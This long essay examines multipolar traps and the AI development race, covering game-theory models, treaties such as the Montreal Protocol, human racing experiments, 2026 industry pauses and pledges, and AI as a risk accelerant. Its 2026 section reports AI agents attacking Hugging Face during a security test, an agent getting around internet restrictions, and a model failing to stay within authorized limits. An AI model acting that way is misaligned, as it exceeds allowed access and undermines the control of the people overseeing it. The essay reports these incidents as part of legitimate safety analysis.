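Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not already consumed everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination. Zvi considers the list incomplete in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. Coordination is the only one of the four that people can bring about by agreement, and it takes several forms. The lab example with D at 500 shows roughly how much each form has to achieve.

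Enforcement penalizes racing. A lab gains 20 by racing against a careful rival, so if both labs are already careful, a penalty above 20 is enough to keep them that way. A penalty above 30 makes care the better choice even against a rival that races. Schmachtenberger observes that a state can keep loggers out of a national forest because its police are stronger than any logging company, but no one has that kind of power over states. A world government would have it, but would also bring its own dangers.

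A penalty deters only if cheats expect to be caught. If inspectors detect half of all violations, the penalty has to be twice as large as it would be if they detected every one. Schmachtenberger says the tricky part of any agreement is knowing that the other side is not secretly breaking it. In a stag hunt, verification can be enough without any penalty, because a lab that can see its rival being careful wants to be careful too.

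Repeated play lets the rivals punish each other for racing. Suppose the labs meet in round after round, and each is careful until the other races, then races forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab gives to a payoff one round later. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that there will be no next round. If both labs stay careful, each gets a total worth 40/(1 − δ). A lab that races gets 60 once and 10 in every later round, which is worth 60 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Care is at least as good if δ ≥ (60 − 40)/(60 − 10), or 0.4. Slower detection raises the δ required. If a lab can hide its racing for three rounds, it gets 60 three times, and the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.4, which requires a δ of at least about 0.74.

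Nintil relies heavily on the point that most people deal with each other again and again, which it argues makes true prisoner's dilemmas rare in social life. It adds that even real prisoners often cooperate. The argument from repetition is persuasive for neighbors and business partners, but much less so for a contest that one side could win for good, because the winner would face no later round in which the loser could retaliate.

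Side payments can make being careful the better choice for each lab. Suppose each lab binds itself to pay the other 31 if the other is careful. If both are careful, the payments cancel out and each keeps 40. A lab that races against a careful rival gets only 60 − 31 = 29. If the rival races, a careful lab gets −20 + 31 = 11, slightly more than the 10 it would get by racing too. These promises still need some enforcement, such as a court or a deposit. A merger goes further by making the rivals one company. Nintil gives the example of PayPal and X.com, whose rivalry had many PayPal employees working 100-hour weeks until the two companies merged on equal terms in 2000.

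Shared norms change what the parties want. Nintil thinks Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 percent selfish, and suggests that their being 95 percent selfish instead would make much of the difference. If that means giving a rival's payoff about a twentieth of the weight of one's own, it is not enough here. For a weight w, taking care is the best response to a careful rival only if 40 + 40w is at least 60 − 20w, so w must be at least one third. Norms can also penalize a reckless project, because staff may refuse to take part and customers may leave.

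Schmachtenberger uses the Sabbath as his example of a successful restraint. Without a common day of rest, he says, some people will work seven days a week and use the advantage they gain to get further ahead, until everyone else has to do the same and nobody has time for children or prayer. A law against working on one day in seven stops this race. The Hebrew Bible prescribes death for breaking it, a penalty he thinks sounds absurd but is so severe that it would rarely have to be used. He adds that the free day gives people time to consider which goals are worth pursuing.

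The Sabbath law was fairly easy to enforce, because the whole community lived under it and neighbors could see who was in the fields. Foreign armies did not observe it. According to the First Book of Maccabees, about a thousand Jews died in the second century BC because they would not fight on the Sabbath, and the survivors decided to defend themselves on that day from then on. The story supports Schmachtenberger's point that restraint must also bind one's rivals. But Jews kept resting on the Sabbath in peacetime, and have done so for two thousand years among people who work on Saturdays, so a group can survive even when its restraint puts it at a real disadvantage.

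### What happened in practice

The best evidence that people can escape such traps without a ruler comes from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and neighbors could check compliance by counting each other's cows.

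The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that the users could change, and monitors who were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties usually began small and rose with repeated offenses, unlike the death penalty that Schmachtenberger admires. Ostrom and her colleagues also ran laboratory games in which players overused a shared resource much less when they could talk to each other, even if they couldn't enforce promises. This is hard to explain if people are as selfish as the simple theory assumes.

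Ostrom also described failures, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka, so her work does not show that communities can always manage a commons. Most of the successes she described involved people who knew each other and expected to stay. Schmachtenberger agrees that people gain little by cheating in small groups, where others soon find out, and he says the worst traps began with the growth of cities and states. Agreements between states are therefore a harder test of his view.

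The Montreal Protocol used nearly every way out of a multipolar trap. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which made refusing to join expensive. From 1990 a fund paid for the changeover in poorer countries, which also had longer to complete it. Verification worked even against an unexpected violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

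But the problem the treaty addressed may have been easier than a prisoner's dilemma. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing out CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. For the United States, the largest economy, the situation therefore resembled the third row of the table. The treaty's rules mattered more for countries that would gain less from a phase-out.

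Nuclear non-proliferation is a harder case, because a state that secretly builds a bomb may gain a great deal. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because American security guarantees gave countries such as West Germany and Japan another reason to do without a bomb.

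The treaty has also failed in some cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left and tested a bomb, and Iraq ran a secret program as a member until its defeat in 1991. Inspectors then gained wider powers in the countries that agreed to them. The treaty also did not stop the nuclear powers from racing each other, and the world's stockpile grew until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

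The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the clearest warning that a ban can fail without enforcement. It banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections, and complaints went to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit until 1992 that the army had caused the outbreak.

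The United States, by contrast, had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty. Its leaders thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and, if they spread, might help poorer enemies. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans. The United States' doubts about the weapons' value were enough for it to leave the race, but without verification its example did not persuade the Soviet Union.

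### Whether piecemeal repair fails

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, like the ozone treaty, shows that a multipolar trap can be repaired while the wider competition continues. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining rivals. This is consistent with game theory, because the ways out of a trap change the payoffs of one contest without changing the payoffs of others.

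The weaker claim that piecemeal repair works only in favorable conditions could still be true. The successes may have been the easy cases, where the harm was plain, cheating was visible and substitutes were cheap. Cheating on biological weapons bans was hard to detect, and fossil fuels lacked cheap substitutes for decades. If the most dangerous technologies usually lack several of these conditions, success on easier problems is little reassurance. Even then, reformers know what to work on, such as better inspection or cheaper substitutes, and need not redesign civilization first.

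Schmachtenberger's defenders can also argue that new dangers may appear faster than governments can make treaties. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments took 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. But later agreements can build on earlier ones. The 2016 agreement on hydrofluorocarbons, for example, amended the Montreal Protocol and used its existing fund and scientific panels.

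The most telling cases are high-stakes ones between rivals who distrust each other. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases, and the world's stockpile has since fallen to around 12,000 warheads. Much of that reduction came after the Cold War ended, so it may show that disarmament is easier once rivalry fades, as Schmachtenberger would expect. But the inspections began while the Soviet Union still existed, and they helped build the trust that later cuts required.

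## Whether the AI race is a multipolar trap

Schmachtenberger regards the development of AI as a multipolar trap for both companies and states. Companies founded to make AI safe, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, join the race they meant to restrain. Developers who mainly see the opportunity move faster than people who study the risks. Governments could slow everyone down, but each fears that a rival state would not do the same. Rapid adoption then makes the race hard to stop. He recalls in Schmachtenberger and Hagens that OpenAI's language model reached 100 million users in roughly six weeks, faster than any earlier technology. Some companies then released similar systems and others built products on them, which made the technology hard to withdraw.

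Competition can hurry developers without trapping them, as in the two-lab example. Two published models give conditions under which it does trap them. One model covers any number of teams, and the other covers a race of many rounds.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

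Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it also adds a chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when se/μ = 1/n, so the equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(en), capped at 1. More teams, more enmity and a lower μ all reduce safety. A lower μ does so because it makes skill matter less relative to cutting corners.

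The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Five hostile teams that know nothing each choose a safety level of 0.4 and have an expected payoff of 0.08. They are in a multipolar trap because each would get 0.20 if all five took full precautions, but no team gains by becoming safer alone. Two teams that also know nothing are not in a trap, because full precautions are already the best choice for each.

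Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and in a large field the winner is seldom weak. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. This is consistent with the value of verification in arms control, which concerns a different kind of knowledge. Companies can see from public rankings of AI models how close their rivals are. Inspectors could tell them whether those rivals are taking precautions, which the teams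 in the model can neither observe nor promise.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modeled an AI race to find when regulation helps. The race has many rounds, and unsafe developers move v times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. Suppose the final prize is large and near. If everyone develops unsafely, they reach it v times as fast, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the group when v(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe behavior spreads by imitation only when p is above the higher threshold of 1 − 1/(3v).

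If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers race although all would gain from safety, and rules help. Above 78 percent, fear of a setback is enough to make developers choose safety. Below 33 percent, developers do better by racing, and rules only hold them back. If the prize is distant, income along the way matters more than finishing first, and careful developers can prosper without regulation.

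A setback in this model harms only the racers, even in a version where it spreads, so the 33 percent does not represent an acceptable risk from advanced AI. Counting the public's losses, as in the two-lab example, would make the dilemma zone much wider. The result about timing is more useful, because leading developers do behave as if the prize were near. For example, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic's published timeline puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, in early 2027.

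### An experiment with people

Both models make assumptions about how competitors behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a similar race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and analyzed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy."

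Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid better immediately, earning a player 2.4 units against a safe opponent, who got 0.6. Two unsafe players earned 2 units each, and two safe players earned 1 each. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race would last nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

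Over nine rounds, two players who were always safe would get 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Compared with mutual safety, mutual racing would therefore leave players much worse off in the two riskier groups and slightly better off in the 10 percent group.

Participants raced in all three groups. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in the other two. The data did not support either of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered beforehand. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not make people more careful, and their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

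The paper's main findings come from later, exploratory analyses. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. For a player who had just played safe and was in an average position in the race, the opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80 percent. In the kind of analysis the researchers had preregistered, however, the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

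The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, the one behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe one, but the effect was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). When both had just made unsafe choices, the estimates add up to a small effect in the opposite direction, with the player in front more likely to choose unsafely again. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to another player's unsafe choices by making unsafe choices themselves.

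Participants could not talk to each other, although communication had made cooperation much more common in Ostrom's laboratory games. They also risked only their own money. Company executives can negotiate, and their mistakes may harm people who never joined the race, so the experiment is at best a rough guide to their behavior.

### Restraint and its limits in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic behaved much like the leader in Armstrong's model, whose care depends on its lead. In February it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models. Anthropic had promised to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports Schmachtenberger's account, since a company founded over safety concerns had made its caution depend on its rivals as a matter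 of written policy.

Anthropic did give up some of its lead out of caution. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, cites a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost it a good part of its several-month lead.

OpenAI's pauses had a different cause, the behavior of its own models. In July, its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security test. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, but says it restarted that run on August 28. In September, it again stopped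 training its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks and remain a leading developer. They are weaker evidence that it can escape a multipolar trap, because an accident makes carrying on less attractive to the company that caused it, and a company that fears for its own systems has reason to stop whatever its rivals do.

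In July, more than 1,000 workers at major AI companies had already asked for something more ambitious, signing a petition for a mechanism to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the petition as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. This demands less than an immediate stop, and it is sensible if companies are in a trap, because they need the mechanism before any of them can safely slow down.

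In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should progress more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had seen little sense in such proposals in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Now he thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

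The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. First, companies would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, nearly the same access as employees so they could check whether each company follows its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

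Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also approved. We would expect such agreement from rivals who dislike a race but cannot leave it on their own, but also from companies that want to look responsible without giving anything up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

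Anthropic's lead also complicates Schmachtenberger's second claim, that people who study risk always lose to people who see only opportunity. Anthropic was founded by people who study risk, so it should not be in front if he is right. His defenders can answer that the company took the lead by joining the race.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins." The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Yet by the end of September the United States and China had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Trump and six technology companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors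 but has no legal force. Fear of rivals did not prevent every agreement, but it may explain why none of these limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

Antitrust law also makes it harder for AI companies to bind each other to a joint safety limit. The rules that protect customers from price-fixing may also prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Asianet Newsable cites a Wired report that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether companies could lawfully coordinate a slowdown. Critics of the September pledges called them a cartel.

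### What happened to the pledges

AI companies kept releasing new products. IBTimes Australia lists a cheaper Claude model and a new ChatGPT interface on October 7, and a Google workplace agent on October 8. These releases did not break the pledges, which had not covered product releases, but they show how little the pledges restricted.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted better security and alignment first. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay that calls the delay substantial, because leading American companies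 are rarely more than a few months apart.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security was still not good enough in January.

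Tech Trenches questions how much the delay means. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when it is ready. It also released two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something. If so, a company in a close race held back without any agreement. It did not leave the race, though, and six weeks is a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei had said would help.

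Amodei's other proposals are better evidence of whether the companies are in a trap. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A company in a trap would behave like this, accepting a short delay alone and a much longer one if its rivals had to wait too. But a market leader might also want the law because waiting would hurt companies trying to catch up. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, and both may be real.

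Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a race to the top, job candidates choose the more responsible company and tell its competitors why, and the competitors then copy its practices. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators fits this account. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Companies also seem more likely to copy practices that barely slow them down, which are the practices for which they least need a way out of a trap.

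Competition between states sets a further limit. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are generally at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead. He would pause American research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

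The disagreement is about how much extra time safety work needs. If a year or two is enough, rules that bind American companies could provide much of that time, but they cannot solve the problem if the work takes a decade. In that case, Schmachtenberger's claim about states matters more than his claims about companies.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Another objection is that people who call the race inevitable help make it inevitable. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, made an influential case against such fatalism in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She observed that people have held back other technologies with obvious uses, such as human cloning. She also questioned whether the situation was an arms race. If powerful AI would probably destroy whoever built it, a country would gain nothing by building it first, even if others were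 trying.

In the two-lab example, such talk can do harm if the game is a stag hunt. Care is then worthwhile for a lab only if the chance that its rival will be careful is above one in three. Speeches about an unstoppable race might lower the lab's estimate of that chance from one half to one quarter. The lab will then race, and so will a rival that reasons the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, both labs race anyway, so the speeches make no difference.

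Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is consistent with the objection but cannot settle it. People who opened with an unsafe move tended to make more of them later, and unsafe moves tended to provoke other unsafe moves, so early expectations may have lasting effects. But every participant read that the game was a race for supremacy. Comparing them with a second group given the same payoffs and more neutral instructions would show how much of the recklessness came from that wording.

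The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay is a better example. He proposed global coordination, but he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and prevent it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a plan for winning the race. China then has a reason to speed up, because the plan relies on an American lead to make Americans feel safe enough to slow down.

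The usual reply is that even if nobody described these incentives, investors would still reward the company with the best model, and armies would still want what their enemies had. People also have to recognize a trap before they can agree on a way out, and in 2026 both employees and executives gave the race as a reason for joint limits. This reply justifies talking about the race, but not calling it inevitable. A developer that says it will slow down if others do is describing the same incentives, but it also gives its rivals a reason to be careful.

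According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic made a promise of that kind before its November delay. Tech Trenches dismissed the promise, arguing that at least one rival would always refuse to join. That is a weakness if the promise requires every competitor to join. A promise that took effect once the two or three leading companies had joined would be easier to trigger, and embedded evaluators could check whether those companies were keeping it.

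## The claim that AI multiplies every other risk

Schmachtenberger believes that AI worsens other dangers as well as adding one of its own, which would make the AI race more important. This accelerant claim rests on a wider view of technology, which holds that tools upset the balance that limits competition among animals, that rivals have to adopt them, and that they change the people who use them.

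### Why tools upset the balance

In Schmachtenberger's example, lions and gazelles stay roughly matched because improvement in one species leads to improvement in the other. He adds in Rutt and Schmachtenberger that radiation, viruses and copying errors cause mutations in all species at similar rates, so no species improves for long while the others stay the same.

Tools are not subject to either limit. A chimpanzee can notice that one rock cuts better than another, but a human can work out that sharpness is the reason and make a rock sharper than any on the ground. Ideas can change within a generation, and one group may have them while its neighbors and its prey do not. Tools also let people leave their habitat. Polar bears stay in the Arctic, but humans who had overhunted one region could make different clothes and move to the next.

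This describes people's relations with wild animals and forests better than their relations with each other. Fish can't invent a defense against a mile-long drift net, but a navy can develop one against a new torpedo, and a bank against a new kind of fraud. In conflicts between people, the outcome depends on whether defenders invent as fast as attackers.

### Compulsory adoption and changed values

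A tool that gives an advantage becomes compulsory, as the plough did in Schmachtenberger's thought experiment. One of his modern examples, in Schmachtenberger and Hagens, is high-speed trading, where a person without AI cannot compete with programs that have it. But a pension fund that holds its shares for twenty years does not need to compete with those programs, so only those who keep trading at high speed are forced to use AI.

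In *Technology Is Not Values Neutral*, the Consilience Project claims more broadly that any worldview that opts out of new technologies loses power. The Amish are a partial exception. Most have refused to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, yet their number in North America has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000, because they have large families and most of their children stay. But they have little influence over nuclear weapons or the climate, and they rely on a state with a modern army to defend them.

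The article's main argument is that tools also change what people value. The plough made farm work easier and harvests larger, as its inventors wanted. According to the Consilience Project, it also favored men's upper-body strength, which changed ideas about the worth of each sex, and it made people less likely to see animals as sacred.

In 2013 the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the first of these effects and found that the descendants of plough-using societies have less equal views of men and women today, even when their parents emigrated. The religious effect is much harder to check, because cities and kingdoms also changed religion. The article's link between bathroom scales and anorexia has a similar weakness, since fashion, advertising and medical diagnosis changed in the same decades.

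Miller notes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that philosophers of technology widely reject the idea that tools are neutral, but he finds it unclear whether talk of values in technology is a factual claim or a figure of speech. The argument about AI requires no more than the factual claim, supported by the plough study, that a tool changes its users' habits and, over generations, their opinions.

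### Artificial fertilizer as a test case

In *Development in Progress*, the Consilience Project argues that people call a change progress when they have counted its benefits and overlooked most of its side effects. It illustrates this with the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertilizer. Crops need nitrogen, and repeated farming depletes the soil of it. Fritz Haber demonstrated the process in the laboratory in 1909, and Carl Bosch had it working on an industrial scale by 1913. The Consilience Project accepts that the process largely freed humanity from famine.

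The Consilience Project then lists more than thirty side effects. Some are direct, such as the dead zones without oxygen that form when fertilizer washes into rivers and feeds algae. Others are remote, such as the growth of cities and the clearing of the Amazon for cattle. The Consilience Project says the strength of the causal connection varies, but it does not rate the items, so a reader cannot easily tell which effects come directly from fertilizer and which ones population growth or bad policy helped cause.

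Published estimates support two of the article's main figures. The article says that almost two-fifths of the people alive today would not exist without the process. The energy scientist Vaclav Smil estimated about 40 percent for the year 2000, and Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated 48 percent for 2008. The article also attributes about 2 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to artificial nitrogen fertilizer. Stefano Menegat and colleagues calculated 2.1 percent for 2018, counting manufacture, transport and the gases that fertilized fields give off.

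A third figure is badly wrong. The article claims that population growth has raised resource use per person more than a hundredfold. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues found that material use per person roughly doubled between 1900 and 2005, while total use rose about eightfold. Population growth also cannot raise use per person by itself.

The health claims are uneven too. The article blames artificial fertilizer for a loss of minerals in food. At Rothamsted in England, scientists have grown wheat on the same field since 1843 and kept samples of the grain. The grain's zinc, iron, copper and magnesium content held steady until the mid-1960s, then fell when the scientists switched to short, high-yielding varieties. Mineral content fell on plots with artificial fertilizer, with manure and with neither, so the new varieties were probably the cause. Breeders wanted plants that could use more nitrogen,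 so fertilizer was at most an indirect cause.

The case does support the claim that technology is hard to give up. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government abruptly banned artificial fertilizer, and rice harvests fell so sharply that the government backed down within months. Rivalry had little to do with the reversal, since even a world without competing states would have billions of people to feed.

### From dual use to omni-use

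The Haber-Bosch process also helped Germany fight the First World War. Explosives need nitrogen compounds, and the ammonia plants let Germany keep making explosives after the British navy cut off its supply of nitrate from Chile. A technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual-use. Schmachtenberger adds that a civilian market makes a military technology harder to control. For example, once people could buy drones for filming, terrorists could buy them too.

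He calls AI "omni-use" because it can improve almost every other technology for almost any purpose. AI could help people design nuclear weapons, drones and viruses, and produce propaganda, because it does the kind of thinking that people use to make tools. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, does not help anyone design a drone or a virus. A program that searches for medicines can also search for poisons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed their own drug-discovery program to favor toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. They did not make any of the molecules, which would have been a separate and difficult task.

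Economists have an older term, "general-purpose technology," for inventions such as electricity that spread through the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. AI probably qualifies. Calling AI "omni-use" adds the claim that it can also provide skill, for example by correcting a poisoner's mistakes, which electricity cannot do. Schmachtenberger thinks the world has been lucky that people who want to cause mass destruction are often poor technologists and cannot organize others. Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack, for instance, failed partly because the cult used a harmless vaccine strain. AI might supply some of the competence such people lack.

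In this view, AI makes its users better at reaching their goals, and its most powerful users are companies, armies and governments that pursue narrow goals at others' expense. AI therefore speeds up the harm they already do. Schmachtenberger counts a system that escapes human control as one more risk among those in the metacrisis, but calls the everyday use of AI "an accelerant to all of them." For climate and natural resources, he relies mainly on the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes an activity such as mining cheaper and so increases total resource use.

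The first step of the argument applies equally to doctors and safety inspectors, and Schmachtenberger himself says AI could speed up work on cancer, fusion and batteries. If AI multiplied every danger and every protection by ten, the overall risk might change little, so he needs to show that AI helps harmful uses more than protective ones.

### When harm outruns defense

His rule that rivalry multiplied by exponential technology self-terminates has the same gap. It includes growth in the power to do harm but not in the power to prevent it.

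Suppose the harm people could do doubles every two years, while every three years better defenses halve the share that gets through. After 12 years, the potential harm is 64 times as great and the share that gets through is one-sixteenth of what it was, so the actual harm has quadrupled. If the potential harm instead doubles every three years and the share halves every two, the potential harm grows 16-fold, the share falls to one sixty-fourth, and the actual harm drops to a quarter.

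If potential harm grows at a rate a and the share that gets through shrinks at a rate d, actual harm after t years is e^((a − d)t) times its starting level, so it keeps growing only if a is greater than d. If people or nature also repair a fixed fraction r of the accumulated damage each year and a equals d, the damage levels off at the yearly harm divided by r, and the world survives if it can bear that much. If a stays greater than d, repair at a fixed rate only delays the point at which the damage exceeds what the world can bear.

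For disasters that allow no recovery, Schmachtenberger's argument does not depend on his claim that the danger is growing. If the risk stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every 20 years, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is only about one in four. Defense therefore has to improve faster than offense, because if it only keeps pace, the risk stays constant and eventually proves fatal. A single invention that is cheap and destructive enough might also overwhelm defenses at once, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "vulnerable world."

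Some past technologies have favored attackers and others defenders. Nuclear weapons favor the attacker, because decoys are cheaper than interceptors and no country can stop a large missile attack. In the twentieth century, air travel and crowded cities helped germs spread, but sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics still cut deaths from infectious disease enormously. However, natural germs adapt only by mutation and selection, whereas an attacker could study a vaccine and plan around it.

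### Evidence from biology

The most direct evidence on AI and dangerous biology comes from a trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. Participants were randomly assigned to a group that could use AI chatbots or a group that had only the internet.

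In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core work, against 6.6 percent in the internet group. With only four or five people completing it in each group, the difference could easily be luck. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). In a later analysis of the pooled tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chance of success.

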